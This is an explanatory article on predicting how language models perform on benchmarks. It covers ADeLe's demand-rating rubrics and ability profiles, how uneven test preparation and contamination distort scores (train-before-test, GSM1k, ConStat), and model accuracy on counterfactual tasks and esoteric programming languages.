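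Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. A puzzle about what follows from statements such as "all A are B" and "no C are D" might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for social understanding. Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to the share of people who could solve an item, so that levels would be comparable across rubrics. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

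OpenAI's GPT-4o applied every rubric to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. The benchmarks include law school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, chemistry, medical calculations and questions about the order of events. Each item also has a nineteenth number, its unguessability: the chance of getting it wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

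The ratings are useful even without a prediction, because a benchmark's name may not reflect what it requires. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but it also requires considerable levels of most of the other abilities. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the *Nature* paper, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. Reports that models can or cannot reason may therefore disagree only because the tests differed in difficulty.

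### A model's ability profile

To profile a model, Zhou and colleagues ran it on all the items and, for each rubric, compared its success rate at different demand levels. They then fitted a logistic curve of the kind used in item response theory, with the rated demand in place of an estimated difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k·(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the model's ability, meaning the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

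Very few items demand only one ability, so each ability's curve includes only items with no higher rating for another ability. An item rated 3 for natural science counts towards the science curve if it is rated 2 for logic, but not if it is rated 4. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, this left about 3,800 items for natural science. The model got 62% of them right, and its natural science ability was 4.3. If the level-5 items were repeated hundreds of times, its average score would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

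A model's profile uses only that model's results, unlike factors, which depend on which other models are in the sample. The profile still depends on the choice of items, because a model that is weak in logic may fail a science item even if the item's logic rating is no higher than its science rating. The fit also assumes no successes at level 20, and this invented point carries half of the total weight. Some models have abilities above 5, and those values depend partly on this assumption.

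The profiles are broadly plausible. Larger models have more knowledge. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information. They also seem better at social understanding, but that result is based on only around 300 items.

### From demands to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model falls two levels short on the second ability, so they predict it will fail. The last row of the table, added here, gives the chance of success that each ability would imply on its own if every curve had a steepness of 1.

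| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

How to combine these chances depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If it can't, the model's chance is at most 12%. If it can do so freely, the average of the four, 67%, may be a better estimate. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 52%. A confident prediction of failure therefore assumes that strength in the other three abilities can't make up for weakness in the fourth.

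Zhou and colleagues tested formulas of this kind on real items, and the best was a compromise between the average and the geometric mean. A random forest, which learns from data how demands combine, predicted better than any of the formulas. It averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items into groups by their ratings, for example by whether the demand for logic is above 3, and uses the success rate in each group as its prediction for new items in that group.

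Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each model on the item ratings and that model's successes and failures. The forest doesn't use the ability profile, so its accuracy is not evidence that the profile is correct.

### Results on new tasks and new benchmarks

The trial covered 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Zhou and colleagues measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

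They compared the demand ratings with two predictors that work directly from an item's text. One averages the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. The other is a small Llama model further trained to predict success. The table's averages give more weight to models that got more items right.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Text embeddings | Trained Llama |
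|---|---|---|---|
| The items, but it had seen others from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

These figures come from the preprint. The demand-rating averages in the *Nature* version are 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, all within 0.001 of the preprint's.

On familiar tasks, the forest using demand ratings had about the same AUROC as the trained Llama. Its AUROC was clearly higher only on new tasks and benchmarks. Once the items had ratings, training the forest took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, while training the Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

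The embeddings score 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than random guessing, so the trained Llama is a more informative comparison. Averaging the word embeddings discards word order, and words that mark a hard question in one benchmark may not do so in another. Withholding a benchmark can also bias the predictions. If the withheld benchmark is hard, the remaining items are easier on average, so a predictor that learned little beyond their average success rate would overestimate the chance of success on the withheld items.

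The withheld benchmarks were also fairly similar to the rest, as all of them consist of text questions with objective answers. Zhou and colleagues removed items that GPT-4o rated as clearly ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered, as well as items on which two grading models disagreed. This reduced the noise in the trial, but real requests are often ambiguous, so performance on them may be harder to predict.

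AUROC measures only whether the predictor ranks items correctly, but an evaluator deciding whether to use a model needs to know its chance of success. With the demand ratings, the predicted chances differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average on familiar tasks and by about 4 on withheld benchmarks. The trained Llama's predictions were off by about 4 and 12 points, so by this measure the ratings were better even on familiar tasks. A prediction of the average score on a new benchmark based on the ratings could still be off by much more than 4 points, because the calculation appears to group items from all benchmarks together, so overestimates on one benchmark can cancel out underestimates on another.

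Microsoft reports that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, and they fell to 0.83 and 0.82 with whole benchmarks withheld. AUROC also differs from accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the items right, so always predicting success would be correct 84% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

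### How much a single difficulty rating can do

Much of ADeLe's success comes from measuring how hard an item is overall. Zhou and colleagues tried replacing the 19 ratings with a single GPT-4o rating of the item's difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5. The AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on withheld benchmarks. The full set of ratings scored 0.75 on the withheld benchmarks, so the single rating provides about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing there.

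Six of the 19 numbers predicted results on withheld benchmarks almost as well as all 19 did, with an AUROC of 0.74. The six were unguessability and the ratings for logical reasoning, abstraction, formal science, identifying relevant information and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Zhou and colleagues chose them by their importance on the same collection of items, which may have raised the AUROC a little.

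These results bear on a dispute about how many abilities models have. The ADeLe team's *ADELE technical blog* argues that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three abilities while describing their performance as jagged (strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on others). It recommends defining a moderate number of abilities in advance instead of extracting factors from benchmark scores. But jagged performance is compatible with a few general abilities if models also differ in how much they practised for each benchmark. Zhou and colleagues' ablations, which removed some of the ratings, suggest that a handful of dimensions provides most of the predictive power. The full set may still help explain failures, since a developer who knows only that a task was too difficult doesn't know what to improve.

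### Why the predictions get worse

The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 when whole benchmarks were withheld. Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for such drops. First, the benchmarks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, and some benchmarks hardly overlap with the others, so withholding one can leave the forest with nothing similar to learn from. Second, the benchmarks contain too few items hard enough to make the strongest models fail. Zhou and colleagues expect that better coverage could make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks.

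A comparison between models casts doubt on both explanations as they stand. The R1-distilled models in the table are small reasoning models trained on the answers of a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Items right | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, benchmarks withheld | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 70% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
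| R1-distilled 7B | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

A shortage of very hard items can't be the main cause of the drop in o1's AUROC. The 7B model's AUROC fell about as much, even though the forest had plenty of that model's failures to train on (more than 7,000). Such a shortage should also make o1 hard to predict on familiar tasks, but o1's AUROC there was slightly above average.

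Every model took the same items with the same ratings, so the gaps in coverage are the same for all of them. Even so, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.13 for the six reasoning models and 0.05 for the nine others. GPT-4o and the 14B reasoning model got almost the same share of items right, but predictions for the reasoning model got much worse. Poor coverage may contribute, but something else must make it more harmful for reasoning models.

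One possibility is that reasoning models were trained intensively on certain kinds of problem, especially mathematics with answers that a program can check. A question with a logic demand of 4 might then be easy for them in a mathematics contest but hard in chemistry, and a forest trained on one benchmark would predict poorly on the other. The trial did not test this. Researchers could test the coverage explanation directly by adding benchmarks to the training data one at a time and checking whether predictions for the withheld ones improve, particularly for reasoning models.

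The single difficulty rating also predicted reasoning models' performance almost as well as the full set of ratings did. With whole benchmarks withheld, the average AUROC for these models was 0.69 with the difficulty rating alone and 0.70 with all the ratings. For the other models, the averages were 0.68 and 0.77.

All 15 models are old, and newer ones will pass even more of the items. Zhou and colleagues ran o1 at its lowest reasoning setting, and it still got 84% right. For stronger models, they propose a second rubric that would split the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. This rubric would also need many more hard items, because the current collection has very few at 5+. Microsoft mentions gains for GPT-5 in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no figures for how well the method predicts GPT-5's successes.

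### Whether human scales fit models

The rubrics describe abilities that psychologists and AI researchers distinguish in people and animals, and the levels refer to the share of people who could solve an item. Models may find different things hard, but there is some evidence that the rubrics are still relevant to them. For each rubric, Zhou and colleagues looked at the items whose level on that rubric was at least as high as on any other. Models did worse on items with higher levels for every rubric except spatial reasoning, although the relationship was weak for social understanding, social science and everyday knowledge.

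The link to human success rates is looser than the rule of thumb implies. Zhou and colleagues describe a well-known psychological test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this test might be level 4 for social understanding, which only about one person in 1,000 should reach by that rule, but most five-year-olds answer it correctly.

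*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to replace the rule of thumb with data. It starts with items that people have answered, then uses a language model to help adjust for differences between those people and the world's population. The estimated success rate determines each item's level. Better calibration should make it more meaningful to compare a model's ability in logic with its ability in social understanding.

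It would matter less for the forest's predictions. A decision tree only checks whether a rating is above or below a threshold, so its predictions depend on the order of the levels, not the distances between them. If every level-5 item became a level 7, the forest could learn the same groups. The forest needs ratings that roughly order items by their difficulty for models, whatever share of people could solve them.

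### A language model as the rater

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's co-authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more until they agreed, and otherwise used the majority rating. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give, while the co-authors' agreement with each other before discussion averaged 0.83. GPT-4o therefore applied the rubrics much as their developers did, but raters from outside the team would have been a more independent check.

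Very hard items are the most difficult to rate. Some human raters disagreed because they lacked the expertise to judge a difficult item, and a language model that cannot solve a problem may also miss what makes it hard. Both the human raters and GPT-4o rated one medical question's demand for applied knowledge a 5, yet GPT-4o chose the right answer from ten options. This one success is weak evidence that the rating was wrong, since a model with an ability of 5 should solve half of such items. But if the highest ratings are often wrong, predictions will lose the most accuracy for the strongest models, which should fail mainly on those items.

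GPT-4o, which rated the items, was also one of the 15 models in the trial and the easiest to predict on familiar tasks. This could have been because its ratings reflected how hard the items were for GPT-4o in particular. Zhou and colleagues repeated the trial with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o was still the easiest to predict. Average AUROC was about the same, at 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on withheld benchmarks. Ratings from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, still gave 0.80 and 0.71. The method evidently doesn't depend on a particular rater, though different language models could share the same mistakes.

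Any mistakes in the ratings will carry over to later work that uses them. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings in a study of propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, as distinct from its abilities.

### Judging atypicality from the text

The atypicality rating is meant to separate ability from familiarity. A model may solve a famous puzzle because it remembers the answer, which is weak evidence that it could solve a new one. But GPT-4o rates atypicality from the item alone, without searching the training data of the model under test. Its agreement with the human raters was 0.83, but they had not seen the training data either, so this shows only that GPT-4o and the raters had similar impressions of what is common.

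Suppose two logic puzzles have the same style and difficulty, but one has been online with its solution for five years and the other is a day old. They would probably get the same atypicality rating, although a model could have memorised only the older one.

Each item also has the same rating for every model, even though models differ in their exposure to it. A developer may have trained one model on thousands of exercises in an unusual format that never appeared in another model's training data. Because each model has its own forest, the predictions can reflect that one model does worse than another on atypical items, but not which of those items a particular model has been trained on.

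The trial provides little evidence on whether the atypicality rating works as intended. Atypicality was the eighth most important input for the OpenAI and Llama models and the tenth for the R1-distilled models. Removing atypicality, volume and unguessability together lowered the AUROC on withheld benchmarks only from 0.75 to 0.73. Zhou and colleagues note that other ratings can partly replace them, because atypical items also tend to be demanding in other ways. For the same reason, a link between atypicality and failure could reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

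A better check would use a model whose training data is public. Researchers could search that data for each item and close variants, then see whether the atypicality ratings match what they find. If the ratings were inaccurate, ADeLe could still predict well for models with ordinary training, but it would overestimate how a model performs on new tasks if the model had succeeded on the sampled tasks because it was trained on similar ones.

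## When some models have practised the test and others have not

A model trained on thousands of four-option questions will usually do better on a four-option exam than an equally knowledgeable model that saw few of them. This advantage comes from task preparation, which most developers consider legitimate. Preparation differs from contamination, in which a model has trained on the exam's own items and could recall the answers.

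Developers can prepare a model for a test deliberately and thoroughly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work in a terminal. The researchers checked these tasks for contamination by searching for copied passages, near duplicates and tasks with the same meaning among 3,251 items from other benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even if the check were perfect, an agent trained on these tasks would still have practised terminal work.

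### A score with a practice bonus

A simple model shows how uneven preparation affects a score matrix. Suppose that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m,b) = ability(m) + bonus(m,b)

where the bonus is what the model gained from practising that kind of task. Let ability have a variance of 1 across models and the bonuses a variance of 0.5, and let the bonuses be independent of ability and of one another. Scores on each benchmark then have a variance of 1.5, and two benchmarks have only ability in common, so they correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67. If all models had practised equally for each benchmark, the bonus would be the same for every model and the correlation would return to 1, apart from noise.

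If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation of the bonuses is 20 × √(0.5/1.5), or about 11.5 points. An evaluator who knew a model's ability exactly, but not its preparation, would typically mispredict its score by that much.

Averaging many benchmarks gives a good estimate of ability if the bonuses from practice are independent, because they cancel out. But a developer who prepares a model for one benchmark often prepares it for others too. Suppose ability has a variance of 1, each bonus has a variance of 0.5, and the bonuses for different benchmarks correlate at 0.5, which gives them a covariance of 0.25. Benchmark scores then correlate at 1.25/1.5, or 0.83, and predict one another better than they would with independent bonuses. For a task that no model has practised, however, even an unlimited number of benchmarks could predict only 1/1.25, or 80%, of the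 variance, compared with 100% if the bonuses were independent.

### The lead of newer models

The best early evidence of such bonuses comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, whose first version appeared in July 2024. They compared 56 base models, which are models without instruction tuning, and asked whether those trained after November 2023 were better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation. They fitted the equation

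accuracy = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is training computation, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same examples of each kind of task, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. Older models gained much more from the practice, presumably because newer ones had already had a lot of it.

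Giving all models the same extra training removes an earlier advantage only if practice has diminishing returns. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning some of the older models, which raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned both these models and the original versions, after which the two groups differed by 0.6 points on each benchmark.

They also checked whether the newer models had simply memorised MMLU. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common-sense questions), normally measure which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it four options to choose from. In this format, newer and older models differed by 1.2 points at most. When the same questions appeared as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC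 Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the continuation format reduced their lead there to less than a point. Practice with multiple choice would explain this pattern much better than memorised questions would.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. There was no comparable change of format to separate the two effects. So the newer models' 19-point lead may have included real mathematical skill, which the older models then acquired during fine-tuning.

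Giving models equal practice can also make small models more useful for prediction. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU only at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, a twenty-third of the computation. Accuracy also followed the logarithm of training computation much more closely, with the R² of a straight-line fit rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

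### Training every model before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to a whole score matrix. They took 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, then tested the resulting 1,464 models on questions kept out of their training.

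They compared two benchmarks' rankings of the models using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.52 means that both benchmarks rank 76% of pairs in the same order.

| | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs in the same order | 76% | 88% |
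| Variance in the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance in the second component, all models | 13% | 7% |
| Variance in the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It changed most for benchmarks that had seemed unusual. The average τ between NQ-Open (a set of factual questions) and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Showing each model five worked examples in the prompt, a much weaker form of preparation, raised the overall average only to 0.61.

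If the 24 benchmarks were standardised and all equally correlated, a first component with 70% of the variance would imply a correlation of 0.69 between any two benchmarks, and one with 86% would imply 0.85. In the simple model above, with the ability variance set to 1, the variance specific to each benchmark would then have fallen from about 0.46 to 0.17. Uneven preparation evidently caused much of the difference between the benchmarks' rankings. The remaining differences include the effects of noise, incomplete fine-tuning and any real differences between the skills.

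Fine-tuning might have made the rankings agree artificially, for instance by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence against this. They measured how well each model predicted the words of texts written in 2025, after all the models had come out. For base models, the ranking before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Something already present in the base models therefore largely determined how well they would do after practice. For instruction-tuned models the agreement was only 0.51, which may be because instruction tuning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

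Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after training for a task, is essentially one-dimensional. That is a fair approximation for this sample, but the models range from 70 million parameters to 200 times that size, and much of the single dimension is scale. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28 after equal training, so two benchmarks still disagreed about which model was better in about 36% of pairs. Someone choosing between models of similar size could not rely on one benchmark to find the best.

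The choice of benchmarks may also have helped a little. The team dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve with fine-tuning. Nearly all the remaining benchmarks are multiple choice, and none requires an agent to work through many steps.

The result concerns models' potential after training, so it does not show that performance in deployment is one-dimensional. Suppose one model scores 80 as released and another scores 65, but both reach 82 after training. A company that plans to train a model on its own data can choose the cheaper one, but a company that will use the model as released should choose the first. The second company needs to know about the advantage that train-before-test removes, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using their method alongside ordinary testing.

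### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training examples, so evaluators who want to prepare all models equally must use other data, and their choice of data can affect the scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different collections of 1,000 examples each. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Preparing every model on the same collection could therefore favour different models depending on which collection is used.

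Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers the benchmark questions repeatedly and earns a reward when an answer matches its most common one, so this stage needs no answer key. Changing the first question changed the MATH-500 score by less than a point. Models that Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 scored almost the same on the other half, which suggests that training on the test questions did little to inflate scores.

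They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that other groups had trained further to reason better. In published results, these versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared once every model had the same preparation. The published scores came from different papers, so differences in harness may account for some of the 27 points. One version, trained on the answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Some further training therefore apparently teaches a model more than it could quickly learn by practising on its own.

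A lack of preparation can also make a capable model look weak. Wang and Heckel tested base models on a benchmark of hospital cases, where a model has to diagnose patients from their histories and test results. The models scored low at first, but after the same kind of practice their accuracy was comparable to doctors'.

### A fresh copy of an arithmetic test

Testing for contamination requires a different experiment, with new items and everything else kept the same. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind, without help from any language model. The initial set had 2,108 problems. Reviewers discarded those that a second person answered differently or that failed a quality check, and the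 team then removed others to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8K.

The two sets seem equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem from GSM1k picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. The team also compared the scores of models older than GSM8K on the two sets. This check is nearly useless for GPT-2, because its largest version solved less than 1% of either set.

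| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4K version) | 78.8% | 74.8% | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Each change has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points, so the change for Mistral 7B alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger for whole families, because nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

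Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either had cleaner training data or had learned to reason well enough that leaked problems made little difference. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and its developer seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A ceiling effect also makes a small drop weak evidence that a model never saw the questions. A model that can solve 93% of such problems without having seen them could gain at most 7 points from memorising the test.

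Contamination explains only part of the drops. If a model has memorised GSM8K, it should assign the text of those problems an unusually high probability. Across models, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their public training data, but their scores hardly dropped. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its items, for example by collecting similar problems or releasing whichever version scores best.

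*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) later found effects of similar size by a cheaper method, changing the numbers in GSM8K questions. With the mildest changes, logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 for Mistral 7B and about 1 for GPT-4o. They fell by 2 points for Phi-3 Mini, although that model had lost 4 points on GSM1k. The discrepancy may be noise, but changing only the numbers also leaves the story and the steps intact, so a model that remembers how to solve the original could still succeed.

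GSM1k similarly fails to detect preparation. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of school mathematics problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so comparing its scores will show no drop. The drops of up to 8 points are therefore consistent with the 19-point lead that disappeared after equal fine-tuning.

### Allowing for practice

An evaluator can start by comparing a model's actual score with the score predicted from other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can still reveal that a model may have seen the test data. A score far above the prediction is a reason to investigate, though a real strength in the subject tested would produce the same gap.

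Testing a model on new questions is the best way to find out whether it has memorised a benchmark, but new questions are expensive. GSM1k cost around $180,000, or about $150 per problem, including the checks. The questions also have to stay private, which is difficult with a commercial model because the evaluator must send them to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues therefore held back a few problems in case the rest leaked.

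Equal preparation is better for choosing a model to train further, but it requires access to the model's parameters or a developer that offers fine-tuning, which rules out some commercial models. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with a second training set, given how much the choice of data affected the scores in Wang and Heckel's trial.

When neither is possible, the evaluator can report the score with an estimate of how much practice raised it. *ConStat* (2024) describes a statistical test for estimating the effect of contamination on a score. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 1.5 72B on HellaSwag, the estimated increase was 8.2 points, with a lower limit of 6.1 at 95% confidence. An evaluator could report the measured 86.4% and add that the model would probably have scored about 78% without contamination.

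How much of a model's gain from practising the test an evaluator should subtract depends on the task they want to predict. The developer has probably prepared the model for other popular benchmarks too, so subtracting the gain would make predictions for those too low. If no model has practised the task, the prediction will be too high unless the evaluator subtracts the gain.

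## Familiar skills in forms rare in training

A model trained mostly on the common form of a task may do badly on a rare form that needs the same skill. For example, it may add numbers reliably in ordinary notation but fail in an unusual one, or write good Python but fail in a language with few published programs. Predicting performance on the rare form from performance on the common one requires knowing whether the skill carries over within a model, which correlations across models cannot establish. Researchers have tested this directly by giving models the same problem in both forms.

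### Evidence that training lacked a task

Developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer what is missing from it. They can look for tasks that are rare on the web, invent new tasks after a model's training has ended, or keep tasks private.

Rarity on the web is the weakest evidence that a form is rare in training. In May 2026, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted the public GitHub projects labeled with each programming language for *EsoLang-Bench*. Python had 684,596. Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, had 2,028, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays, had 11. A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), counted files in a large code collection instead and found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. The ratio of Python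 to Brainfuck is about 340 in the first count and about 100,000 in the second, so neither count precisely measures what models have seen.

A model may also have trained on some examples of a rare language. If a training set had 100 million Python files, the second ratio would imply 1,000 Brainfuck files. A developer could also generate any number of Brainfuck exercises and check the answers automatically. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no reason to do this, because such languages have almost no commercial value. This is plausible, but less so once a well-known benchmark uses these languages.

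Performance on a task invented after training ended is stronger evidence, because the model cannot have trained on it. But the model may still have trained on similar tasks. The arithmetic problems in GSM1k, for example, were new but closely resembled thousands of older ones. Performance on a language or game with new rules is better evidence, provided the rules aren't just lightly altered versions of familiar ones.

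Storing test items privately extends this protection to later models, but again only for those items. Claims of privacy also need checking, since Sharma and colleagues call their test cases private but loaded them from the public EsoLang-Bench dataset. This probably made little difference, because the two best models in their trial, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out before or around the time the benchmark was first published.

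The three kinds of evidence can also support one another. Sharma and Chopra plan to create a private test set in little-known or newly created languages and, from November 2026, to write at least 40 new private problems every six months. A good score in a private, newly created language would be hard to explain by practice in that language.

### Changed rules and uncommon answers

In an early series of experiments, reported in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed only one rule of a familiar task. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9. A model that just repeated what it had learned about base 10 would answer 89, which isn't a base-9 numeral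 because base 9 has no digit 9.

The experiments covered 11 tasks and used GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). All the models did substantially worse on the altered versions than on the ordinary ones, whether or not the prompt told them to reason step by step. In most cases they still did better than chance.

The models may have done worse because they had not understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added simpler questions to test comprehension. For base 9, such a question could be which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding explains little of its drop.

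The results are evidence of partial transfer, since a model with no general procedure should have done no better than chance. They are weaker evidence for the view, sometimes drawn from them, that models only recite. People who add fluently in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, from lack of practice. For prediction, the size of the drop matters more than its cause, and a test in base 10 would have greatly overestimated accuracy in base 9.

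*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) traces such effects to training language models to predict the next word of a text. It reports that accuracy depended on how common the task and the correct answer were.

One of their tasks was rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". A shift of 12 places would give "omf" and takes the same work, but people use it far less often. A program that applied the general procedure would do equally well at both. The frequency of the answer also matters, because a model trained to produce likely text may replace an unusual correct answer with a more ordinary wrong one. An evaluator who tests decoding only on everyday sentences could overestimate how well a model decodes serial numbers or unfamiliar names.

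McCoy and colleagues thought it remarkable that a system trained on next-word prediction could do rot-13 at all, and they did not mean to dismiss language models. The models in both sets of experiments are now old and worked without tools. The more recent experiments with programming languages allow a comparison of performance with and without tools.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

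EsoLang-Bench has 80 short programming problems in four levels of difficulty. An easy one is to add two integers, and one of the hardest is to count how many pairs of numbers in a list are out of order. A model has to solve each problem in five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as curiosities or challenges. All five can in principle express any program that Python can:

- Brainfuck moves a pointer along a row of memory cells and changes each cell one step at a time.
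- Befunge-98 arranges its commands on a grid, and the program can run left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything out of functions.
- Shakespeare performs calculations through the dialogue of a play.

Each problem has six test cases, and a program counts as a solution only if its output is exactly right on all six. The prompt includes documentation for the language. One of the researchers used the same documentation and an interpreter (a program that runs code in the language) to solve most of the problems, so the documentation is sufficient at least for those. The researchers did not measure how well other programmers would do.

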